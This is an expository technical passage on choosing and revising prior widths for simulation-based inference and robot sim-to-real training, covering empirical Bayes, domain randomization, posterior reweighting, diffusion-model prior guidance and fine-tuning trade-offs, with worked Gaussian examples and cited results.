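Most simulators have no simple formula linking the prior to the variance of the data. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, use the network to fit the prior. They train the network on data simulated from an initial prior, run it on every real case and average the resulting posteriors. That average becomes the next simulator prior. To draw from it, the program picks a real case at random and samples parameters from that case's posterior. It then simulates new data, retrains the network and repeats the process.

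Replacing the prior with the average posterior once is not enough, because each posterior still depends on the initial prior. *Sourcerer* (2024) calls using the average posterior as the prior "intuitive but incorrect". In the Gaussian example, with plenty of real cases and an ideal network, starting at $\tau = 1$ gives 1.32, 1.63, 1.84 and 1.93 in the first four rounds, approaching 2. Starting at $\tau = 3$ gets close to 2 in fewer rounds, with 2.22 and 2.07 in the first two.

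Shen and colleagues prove that, with an ideal network and unlimited real cases, the simulated data come to match the real data. The proof also assumes that some prior can reproduce the real data and that the initial prior includes all the values that prior needs, which is another reason to start with a wide one. They report better accuracy than with a fixed prior on several scientific simulators and on real data, including measles reports from 40 UK cities.

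A prior that matches the data can still be wrong. The prior converges to the real distribution of parameters only if different priors always produce different data, and an unknown offset breaks this condition. For example, a mean square of 5 fits $\tau = 2$ with no offset and $\tau = 1$ with an offset variance of 3 equally well, and more real cases from the same instrument can't show which is right.

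An earlier method, *Neural Empirical Bayes* (Vandegar, Kagan and colleagues, 2020), has the same limit. It trains a network to approximate the simulator's probabilities, then searches for the prior that makes the observations most likely. In the paper's tests, it recovered the true prior only "up to symmetries". *Sourcerer* chooses the prior with the highest entropy, roughly the most spread out, among those that reproduce the data. This is a reasonable convention, but the data don't favour that prior over the others. A separate measurement of the offset could distinguish between them.

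A fitted width also compensates for errors elsewhere in the simulator. If the simulator assumes an error variance of 1 but the real variance is 3, the fit still gives $\tau = 2$, although the right value is 1.4.

### Real data with known answers

With some labelled real cases, the modeller can compare prior widths by training a network at each width and testing them all on those cases. The most useful single measure is the log loss. Squared error alone isn't enough, because a prior that is too narrow can give the same squared error as one that is too wide but a much larger log loss.

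A dozen or so labelled cases are rarely enough to choose between hyperparameter values. If the real width is 2, the network trained with $\tau = 3$ beats the one trained with $\tau = 1$ by an average of 0.48 nats per case after one measurement, but the standard error of that average is 0.36 nats with 20 cases and 0.23 with 50. Coverage is even noisier. A predictor whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time will still cover at least 18 of 20 cases about a fifth of the time. Coverage is still worth checking because low coverage indicates specifically that the intervals are too short or in the wrong place, whereas the log score mixes accuracy with calibration.

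*Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) uses a statistical test to decide whether adding a given synthetic dataset to a real one would improve the trained model. The test is designed to need as few real test cases as possible, and the user can choose the loss, such as prediction error or the time a robot takes to finish a task. A modeller choosing between widths could make the same comparison with one synthetic dataset per width.

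The labelled cases have to come from the population the predictor will be used on. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that adds synthetic patients to its limited records and sees its clinical model improve in internal cross-validation. If the model is meant for a different mix of patients, that improvement is weak evidence of how well it will do, just as good results on the simulator used for training are weak evidence of how well a predictor will do on real data.

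### Automatic widening in robot control

Robotics researchers have done the most to automate the choice of parameter ranges. Their networks are usually *policies*, which choose actions and are trained to maximise the average reward over the simulator prior. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, which trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019, starts with almost no variation and widens a parameter's range when the policy performs well at the edge of that range.

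DORAEMON, a later method, makes width itself the objective. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, write $\nu_\phi$ for the simulator prior with hyperparameters $\phi$, $H$ for its entropy and $G(\pi,\phi)$ for the share of simulated attempts in which the policy $\pi$ succeeds. Each update solves

$$\max_{\phi'}\; H(\nu_{\phi'}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\pi,\phi') \ge \alpha, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\nu_{\phi'}\,\|\,\nu_{\phi}) \le \epsilon$$

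The first constraint sets a minimum success rate $\alpha$, and the second keeps the new prior close to the current one.

In each round, the program draws simulator parameters from the current prior, runs the policy once with each draw and trains it on the results. It then reweights these runs to estimate how often the policy would succeed under a slightly different prior, without extra simulations. If the success rate is at least $\alpha$, the program widens the prior as far as the two constraints allow. If the rate is below $\alpha$, it first looks for the nearby prior with the highest estimated success rate. If that rate is still below $\alpha$, the program adopts this prior and starts the next round without widening it.

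Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a motorised cart balancing on a slope of unknown angle. If the motor's maximum force is half the cart's weight, no policy can hold the cart on slopes steeper than 30 degrees. With a perfect policy and a uniform prior, the simulated slopes could extend to 60 degrees in either direction at $\alpha = 0.5$, and to 37.5 degrees at $\alpha = 0.8$. Their program uses Beta distributions, so its ranges would differ somewhat. They used $\alpha = 0.5$ in all their main experiments, deliberately exposing the policy to many cases it can't solve.

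In a test on a real robot arm, the policy had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 cm of a target. The simulator varied 17 parameters, and each method had 30 real attempts. In the table, AutoDR is OpenAI's method, and LSDR is another that adjusts the prior during training.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Average final distance, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
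| No variation | 15% | 13% | 8.1 cm |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% | 7.4 cm |
| AutoDR | 30% | 27% | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% | 2.7 cm |

DORAEMON had 18 successes to LSDR's 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The policies trained on the full ranges clearly failed, but the problem was training, since they hardly ever succeeded in simulation either. In some simulated tasks, DORAEMON eventually reached the full ranges and still beat the policies trained on them from the start. Ranges that are too wide to start with can therefore be suitable later in training.

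DORAEMON measures the success rate in simulation, so it finds the widest prior that the policy can handle, regardless of the range of real conditions. Similarly, in the Gaussian example, the widest prior that keeps the squared error on simulated data at or below 0.8 has $\tau = 2$, and a limit of 0.9 gives $\tau = 3$. Using the simulated score as a constraint avoids the collapse to the narrowest prior, but the result then depends on the chosen limit and uses no real value of $\theta$.

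### Using real performance to choose simulations

Other methods use real data. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes two. SimOpt (2019) adjusts the prior over simulator parameters until simulated movements match recorded real ones, much as empirical Bayes does. BayRn (2021) searches for the prior that produces policies with the highest reward on the real robot.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, frame this second approach as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a policy on a given prior over simulator parameters, and the outer problem is to change that prior to improve the policy's real performance. They searched over the mean and variance of every simulator parameter, 9 parameters for a hopping robot and 15 for a walking robot. Performance rose by an average of 102% for the hopper and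 80% for the walker.

The "real" world in these experiments was a second simulator, though, so the results show that the search works but not how well it would work on hardware. The gains also partly reflect a crude starting point, in which every parameter had a variance of 1, and they come from shifting the centres of the ranges as well as changing their widths. On a physical robot, every step of the outer search would require training new policies and testing them on the robot.

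*Active Generative Simulation* (Ma, Saxena and colleagues, October 2026) presents MetaGenSim, a method that needs much less real data and learns which simulations to generate. The final policy trains on real and simulated demonstrations together. MetaGenSim starts with 10 real demonstrations of the task and 800 simulated ones spread evenly over the user's chosen ranges of simulator settings. A second network, the rater, weights each simulated example. MetaGenSim trains a policy on the weighted examples for a few steps, measures the policy's error on real demonstrations held out for validation, and adjusts the rater to reduce that error. It then averages the ratings over each demonstration, estimates which simulator settings score well, and generates new demonstrations near those settings.

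Ma and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm, such as stacking cubes and hanging a mug, with 20 attempts per task. Policies trained on the real demonstrations alone completed 26 of 80 attempts. They completed 23 when simulations drawn evenly from the full ranges were added, and 58 with simulations chosen by MetaGenSim, about the same as the 57 with simulations that an expert had matched to the real scene by hand. On two tasks, increasing the evenly drawn simulations from 1,600 to 8,000 gave no improvement, while 800 chosen by MetaGenSim did much better.

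Here, narrowing the prior around the real set-up worked far better than keeping it wide. But real demonstrations were available to guide the narrowing, and the policies ran in conditions like those in the demonstrations. The method doesn't enforce diversity, and Ma and colleagues warn that a narrow set of real demonstrations can yield a narrow training distribution. If the lighting or the camera might change after training, ten demonstrations from one afternoon would be a poor guide to how wide the prior should be. The user also has to set the outer ranges, and the rater can't score a setting outside them.

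### Narrow, wide and intermediate ranges for a walking robot

Direct comparisons of several range widths are rare. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) compares policies trained with three sets of ranges to make a 180 cm, about 100 kg humanoid robot walk at a commanded speed. The table shows some of the ranges and the typical error in forward speed.

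| Ranges | Friction and limb mass, relative to standard | Motor strength | Delay | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8–1.2 | ±10% | 0–5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6–1.4 | ±20% | 0–10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4–1.6 | ±30% | 0–15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

These errors almost certainly come from simulation, because the figure for the reference ranges, 0.2013 m/s before rounding, is identical to the one Cha and colleagues report for policies trained in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested in another, MuJoCo, at standard settings. If this is the same cross-simulator test, differences in how the two programs calculate the physics would help explain why the narrow ranges did worst at standard settings, where one might expect them to do best. Sideways and turning speeds hardly differed between the three sets.

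Policies trained with the reference ranges walked well on a laboratory floor, but they all fell on a soft gym mat when the real robot had heavier feet and extra batteries. Policies trained with random joint forces generated by small neural networks stayed upright. No setting of the randomized parameters reproduced a soft floor, so choosing better widths for the ranges would probably not have been enough.

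Cha and colleagues attribute the loss from very wide ranges to cautious behaviour, which Lee also describes. This caution is different from predictive uncertainty. Suppose a robot can't sense how slippery the floor is, and its reward is its speed, or zero if it slips. If the simulator draws the speed at which it slips uniformly from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s, the best speed is 0.9 m/s. If the range is 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, the best speed is 0.75 m/s, even though the robot slips on a quarter of the simulated floors. On a real floor with a limit of 1.0 m/s, the robot trained on the wider range is needlessly slow.

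A predictor trained on the same wide range would give a range of 0.5 to 1.5 m/s for the slipping speed. Its user could test the floor, find that the limit is about 1.0 m/s and drive faster. The policy outputs only a speed, so its user can't tell how much of the slowness is due to caution or remove that caution without changing the policy. A policy that remembers recent movements can infer some of the conditions and become less cautious, which is why Tiboni and colleagues gave theirs a short history as input. For these reasons, the best width for a walking policy is a poor guide to the best width for a predictor that reports its uncertainty.

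### A procedure

For a learned predictor, these methods fit together in the following order.

1. Decide what the predictor is for and whether false confidence or vague answers would cost more. It is best to do this before seeing any scores.
2. Measure whatever parameters an experiment can pin down. Set the other ranges from expert knowledge, lean towards the wide side and keep plausible dependencies between parameters.
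3. Compare simulated data with real data. If real data fall outside the simulations, widen a parameter that could explain them, or add a mechanism if no parameter could. If they bunch in the middle, the prior may be wider than necessary.
4. With several dozen unlabelled real cases or more, fit the width and calculate how uncertain the fit is. With only a handful, keep the expert's range unless the data clearly contradict it.
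5. Train networks at three or so widths, such as the fitted one, half of it and double. Add simulations at each width to see whether the answers still change. For a box-shaped prior, the tail-width formula given earlier shows how much of the budget any padding would use.
6. Compare the networks on labelled real cases or, if there are none, on another simulator. Look at the log score first, then at coverage and interval length.
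7. If the two kinds of mistake cost about the same, take the width with the best log score. If overconfidence costs more, take the widest prior whose log score is not clearly worse than the best. If vagueness costs more, as when a survey only ranks candidates for a closer look, take the narrowest such prior whose coverage is acceptable.
8. Check the chosen network on real cases that played no part in the choice.

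The example of five measurements with a fitted width of 2 shows how the seventh step can help. The real width could plausibly be as large as 5.4. If it is, 95% intervals from a network trained with $\tau = 2$ contain the true value only 81% of the time, compared with 95% for a network trained with $\tau = 5.4$. The wider prior makes each interval only 10% longer, which is worthwhile if missing the true value would have serious consequences.

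## Training broadly and narrowing the prediction afterwards

The procedure above uses one prior width both to generate training data and to make predictions, but the two widths can be chosen separately. A modeller can train a network on a wide prior, so that the training data include cases like the real one, and then assume a narrower prior when interpreting a particular measurement. Zhao, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *Spectra*, mention gravitational-wave astronomy, where the mergers detected so far can inform the prior for the next one. Retraining the network each time the prior changes would lose much of the speed that makes it useful.

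### Reweighting the posterior

Write $p_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ for the prior that generated the training data and $p_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ for the prior the user wants to assume. By Bayes' theorem, the new posterior is proportional to $p_{\text{new}}(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)$. Multiplying and dividing by the old prior gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(\theta \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}\; p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}\; p_{\text{old}}(\theta \mid x)$$

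The new posterior is therefore the old posterior times the ratio of the two priors. The user draws samples from the trained network and weights each one by that ratio. The user doesn't have to calculate the probability of the data or run new simulations. The padded-box networks described earlier use the same ratio inside the training loss.

For the measuring instrument with noise variance 1, a network trained with $\tau = 10$ gives an estimate of 2.97 for a measurement of 3, with a 95% interval of ±1.95. Switching to $\tau = 1$ means weighting each sample by $\exp(-0.495\,\theta^2)$, which changes the estimate to 1.5 and the interval to ±1.39. An ideal network trained with $\tau = 1$ would give exactly the same result, so training with the wider prior does not make the final interval wider.

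Unequal weights reduce the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. For weights $w_i$, it is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. In this example, 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 870 when the measurement is 0, about 200 when it is 3 and only 15 when it is 5. The further the measurement is from zero, the more the new posterior depends on the tail of the old one, where samples are few and the network is probably less accurate.

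The loss compounds with each additional parameter. If there are ten parameters, each with its own measurement of 1.4, a typical size under the new prior, then 1,000 samples are worth about 10. With twenty parameters they are worth less than one, and a single sample carries nearly all the weight.

Reweighting also can't make up for having few training simulations in the narrower range. Only 16% of values drawn with $\tau = 10$ lie between −2 and 2, compared with 95% of those drawn with $\tau = 1$. With four parameters, only about 2 out of 3,000 simulations drawn with $\tau = 10$ would have all four values in that range.

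### Where the rule breaks down

Going from a narrow prior to a wide one is much harder. If the network trained with $\tau = 1$ and the user wants $\tau = 10$, half of the new posterior for a measurement of 3 lies above 2.97, but only about 19 of 1,000 samples from the network do. With a uniform training prior, the ratio's denominator is zero outside the training range, and the network returns no samples there to reweight. Yang, Rissanen and colleagues (2025) point out in *PriorGuide* that the network is also unreliable where it had few training examples.

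The rule also requires the network to output the parameter whose prior is changing. Suppose a network trained with $\tau = 3$ and an unknown offset of standard deviation 1 outputs only $\theta$. For a single reading of 3, it gives an estimate of 2.45 with a variance of 1.64. A laboratory then finds that the offset's standard deviation is only 0.1. The correct estimate is now 2.70 with a variance of 0.91, but the user can't get it by reweighting the samples of $\theta$. The correct weight for each value of $\theta$ is the ratio of the new prior to the old, averaged over the offsets compatible with that value and the reading, and the network doesn't output those offsets. If it had output $\theta$ and the offset together, reweighting 1,000 joint samples would have given an effective sample size of about 140.

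This is a practical problem because many predictors don't output such "nuisance" parameters. The network in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) estimates one target quantity from two datasets that may not be fully comparable. Its simulator draws the target and the nuisance parameters together, but the network outputs only a mean and a variance for the target. A prior that the user can't revise afterwards therefore partly determines how much the network borrows from the second dataset. A PFN is an extreme case, since it averages over the entire mechanism and outputs only the missing value.

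A modeller who expects to revise the prior on a nuisance parameter can train the network to report that parameter, or can make the prior an input. Ko and Domke (2026) take the second approach in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, with a network that takes a description of the prior and the likelihood along with the data. The network works across different models without retraining, but its output is always a Gaussian approximation. Each model must also be written as a list of standard components, which rules out many simulators.

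### Changing the prior inside a diffusion model

Reweighting fails in high dimensions because it can only reuse samples from the old posterior. PriorGuide and Spectra use the old network to generate samples directly from the new posterior. Both require a *diffusion model*, a network trained on simulated parameters with varying amounts of added noise. Given a noisy value, it outputs the *score*, the gradient of the log density. Sampling starts from pure noise and follows the score in small steps as the noise level falls.

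Changing the prior adds one term to the score:

$$s_{\text{new}}(z) = s_{\text{old}}(z) + \nabla_z \log \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)} \,\Big|\, z, x\right]$$

The expectation averages over all the noise-free parameters that could have produced the noisy value $z$. The network doesn't provide their distribution, so PriorGuide approximates it with a Gaussian. It also approximates the prior ratio with a mixture of Gaussians. The first approximation becomes exact as the noise vanishes, and PriorGuide adds correction steps at each noise level to reduce the remaining error. With 25 noise levels and 8 corrections at each, every sample takes 225 passes through the network.

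Spectra has no such approximation for ratios of the form $\exp(a\cdot\theta - \kappa\|\theta\|^2/2)$, which include any change from one normal prior to another that alters precision equally in every direction. Multiplying Gaussian noise of variance $v$ by this ratio gives another Gaussian with a different centre and variance, so the new score follows from a single query to the old network:

$$s_{\text{new}}(z, v) = \frac{a - \kappa z}{D} + \frac{1}{D}\, s_{\text{old}}\!\left(\frac{z + va}{D},\, \frac{v}{D}\right), \qquad D = 1 + \kappa v$$

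For the instrument, changing $\tau$ from 10 to 1 gives $a = 0$ and $\kappa = 0.99$. At a noise variance of 1, the program queries the old network at about $z/2$ and a noise variance of about 0.5. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other positive ratio allows such an exact conversion. They handle more complicated priors as mixtures, choosing one component for each sample. The program must re-estimate the component probabilities for each new observation, which takes more computation as the number of components grows.

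Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on six problems. The new prior was a normal distribution with a fifth of the training prior's standard deviation. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier in distinguishing each method's samples from those of a reference posterior, so 0.5 is ideal and 1 is worst.

| Problem | Old posterior | Reweighting | PriorGuide | Spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moons (2 parameters) | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
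| SLCP (posterior with several peaks) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Multisensory perception | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian linear, 10 parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian linear, 20 parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Reweighting is competitive when there are two parameters but useless when there are ten or twenty, as the calculation above suggests. Spectra was slightly more accurate than PriorGuide on the less regular problems and generated samples 2.4–3.2 times as fast. The chosen shifts favour Spectra because they all belong to the family it handles exactly, but it also did better on correlated priors outside that family.

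In their own tests, Yang and colleagues compared PriorGuide with ACE, a network that trains on many different priors and takes the user's prior as an input. ACE is faster but accepts only a separate prior for each parameter. With strongly informative priors, PriorGuide matched the reference posterior better than ACE on all six problems. On the linear problem with 20 parameters, though, its samples under these priors were almost as far from the true values as the unadapted network's and nearly three times as far as ACE's, even though its posterior appeared closer to the reference. A few stray samples might explain the discrepancy. With mild priors, PriorGuide did slightly worse than the unadapted network on the perception problem (0.88 against 0.86).

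### Supplying the prior as example datasets

Users often can't write their prior as a formula but do have data from similar cases. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) train a PFN-style transformer to infer the prior from such data. Its input is 20 example datasets of 50 rows each, followed by the dataset of interest. To generate a training example, the program draws the hyperparameters of a prior, then draws 21 tasks from that prior. The network learns to use the first 20 to infer what the last is likely to be. This is conceptually the empirical Bayes of the previous section, done in one pass through a network.

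The main test used regression tasks with eight coefficients, normally distributed around a common mean between −8 and 8. The transformer's predictions were almost as close to the exact answer as those of a hierarchical sampler that was given the form of the model, and the transformer was orders of magnitude faster. A network without the example datasets did worse, especially with few rows of target data. Zhu and colleagues also checked that the transformer wasn't just pooling all the rows. When they held the target data fixed and changed the examples, its predictions stayed much closer to the correct posterior than to the pooled one.

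The approach still depends on the priors used in training. A network trained only on nearly normal priors (Student's t with about 20 degrees of freedom) handled tails as heavy as those at 2.7 degrees of freedom. For still heavier tails, where the variance is infinite, training had to include heavy-tailed priors. The sampler had almost the same limits, so these limits seem to come more from the assumed range of priors than from the network.

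More examples can also make predictions worse. For one network trained with up to ten example datasets, divergence from the exact answer fell from 0.0064 with one example to 0.0014 with ten, then rose to 0.029 with fifteen, probably because the input was longer than any it had trained on. The computation for attention also grows with the square of the input's length. Twenty examples of the same size as the target make the input 21 times as long, which requires about 440 times as much computation for attention.

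Zhu and colleagues tested the network on real temperature records, giving it two example datasets from the same region at other times. When they trained it on the whole of 2019, the examples improved the log loss from −2.02 to −2.33, and they helped about as much in 2020. When they trained it on only the first half of the year and tested it on the second, the examples worsened the log loss from −0.39 to 7.13. The examples had clearly helped on validation data from the end of the first half, so choosing a model by its validation results, as is usual, would have meant choosing the worse one.

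### Concentrating simulations near the observation

Kelly and colleagues' preconditioned NPE, introduced earlier as a remedy for extreme simulations, narrows the set of simulations and leaves the prior alone. Its weights don't change the exact posterior, because a weight $w(x)$ that depends only on the simulated data $x$ cancels:

$$\frac{w(x)\,p(\theta, x)}{\int w(x)\,p(\theta', x)\,d\theta'} = p(\theta \mid x)$$

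The user therefore keeps the wide prior and its uncertainty, but the network only has to learn the posterior for data like the real data. One version trains a random forest to predict the parameters, then gives weight to simulations that often end up in the same leaf as the observation. Another runs a short search for simulations close to the observation.

One test used six linked time series, and the "real" data had a constant drift that the simulator lacked. The task included estimating the noise level, which had a true value of 0.1 and a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Ordinary NPE had a typical error of 0.49 and 100% coverage. The prior alone would give the same error, so the network had apparently learned nothing about the noise, and its full coverage came from intervals too wide to be useful.

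Weighting with the forest reduced the error to 0.14, but coverage fell to 50%. Adding a correction for data that the simulator can't reproduce reduced the error to 0.02 and raised coverage to 98%. The correction alone left the error at 0.48. Concentrating the simulations helps a network learn, but it isn't enough when the simulator can't produce the observed data, because even the closest simulations differ from them.

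### A simulator as a prior for real data

When real data are labelled, a model can learn from them directly, with the simulator supplying its prior. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) does this with SimPEL, which learns how a system moves from one state to the next. SimPEL's prior is a distribution over functions. Each sample from it combines the simulator, run with random parameters, with a smooth random function drawn from a Gaussian process to represent the simulator's errors. A group of neural networks then trains on the real data while staying close to functions that are plausible under this prior, and the disagreement among the networks measures the remaining uncertainty.

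The gap can be learned from cases with known answers. Suppose the instrument's offset has a standard deviation of 1 and stays the same from case to case. One reading of each of nine objects of known value cuts the offset's variance from 1 to 0.1. With $\tau = 3$ and unlimited readings of a new object, this calibration reduces the posterior variance of the object's value from 0.90 to 0.10, which unlabelled readings of that object could not do, however many were taken.

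Treven and colleagues tested SimPEL on a pendulum, gene expression in single cells, a greenhouse and a race car, using a simple simulator as the prior and a detailed one in place of reality. SimPEL did best overall when data was scarce and matched the best of the other methods when data was plentiful. The added gap function mattered only for the pendulum, whose simple simulator omitted friction and air resistance. In the other three, varying the simulator's parameters was apparently enough to make up for the missing physics.

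They also used SimPEL to teach a real radio-controlled car to park in reverse, with a simulator that ignored how tyres slide. The car parked almost perfectly by the tenth attempt, and learning took about half as many attempts as it did without the simulator. The user still has to choose the size and smoothness of the gap between simulator and reality in advance. If the assumed gap is too small, a small real dataset will not outweigh the simulator's errors.

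### Forgetting after adaptation

Fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on real data, is a simpler way to narrow a broadly trained network. In *Sim+Real*, Rautela, Scheinker and colleagues (2026) compared it with *joint training*, in which every update uses one batch of simulated data and one of real data. They made eight comparisons, training networks of two sizes on each of four fluid systems, including flow around a cylinder and around a foil.

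Fine-tuning had the lowest error on real data in six of the eight, and joint training in the other two. But fine-tuning raised the error on simulated data by 151–609% compared with training on simulations alone. Joint training avoided most of that increase, and its errors on simulated data were 60–87% lower than fine-tuning's. It was also much better at predicting pressure, which the simulations included but the experiments did not measure.

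The explanation is short. Let $g_s$ and $g_e$ be the gradients of the simulation error and the experimental error. A small fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the simulation error by about

$$-\eta\, g_s \cdot g_e$$

which is positive whenever the two gradients point in conflicting directions. Nothing in fine-tuning counteracts this, whereas joint training includes $g_s$ in every step.

If a network will only be used in conditions like those in the experiments, its error on simulated data matters little, and fine-tuning is the natural choice. Joint training won every time on Rautela and colleagues' headline score, which treats simulated and real data as equally important. Forgetting is more worrying if the real data cover only a small part of the conditions the network will face, because it relies on what it learned from the broad simulations for the rest. The study doesn't include real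 data from outside the fine-tuning conditions, which would be needed to test this.

Very little simulated data may be enough to limit the damage from fine-tuning. In *Frozen in Time*, Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 19 kinds of simulated physics, first on simulated flow around a cylinder and then on laboratory measurements of the same flow. After 20 passes through the cylinder simulations, errors on its original tasks had risen by anywhere from 7% to a factor of 35. The largest ratios are partly due to tiny initial errors. Performance worsened most on tasks that resembled the cylinder flow in the network's internal representation and changed a lot between frames.

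Adapting to the laboratory data then raised the error on simulated cylinder flow from 0.045 to 0.377. When 1% of the training data in this stage came from the simulations, the error stayed below 0.13, and the network still adapted to the real flow. Mian and colleagues replayed only cylinder simulations, so it is unclear whether such a small share would also preserve the network's accuracy on the 19 original kinds of physics.

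### When the narrow prior is wrong

All these methods gain precision from information about the real case, such as a revised prior, similar datasets or labelled measurements. If that information is wrong, the original failure returns. When the instrument's true value is 3, reweighting the $\tau = 10$ network to $\tau = 1$ gives 95% intervals that contain the truth only 41% of the time, the same as training on the narrow prior. The temperature forecasts failed in a similar way, because the network learned to use the examples in one half of the year and was then applied in the other.

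A broadly trained network does at least make some wrong priors visible. If both priors are normalised, the average weight over its posterior samples equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{old}}(\theta \mid x)}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}\right] = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which shows how well each prior predicted the measurement. Going from $\tau = 10$ to $\tau = 1$, it is 7.1 for a measurement of 0, 0.78 for 3 and 0.016 for 5. A measurement of 5 is thus 64 times less probable under the narrow prior, which is a good reason to distrust that prior. The check can't detect an instrument that reads 3 units too high when the true value is 0, because a measurement of 3 is unremarkable under either prior.

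Reweighting takes almost no computation, so a user can report the answers under both priors. A reader who doubts the narrow prior can then use the answers from the wide one.
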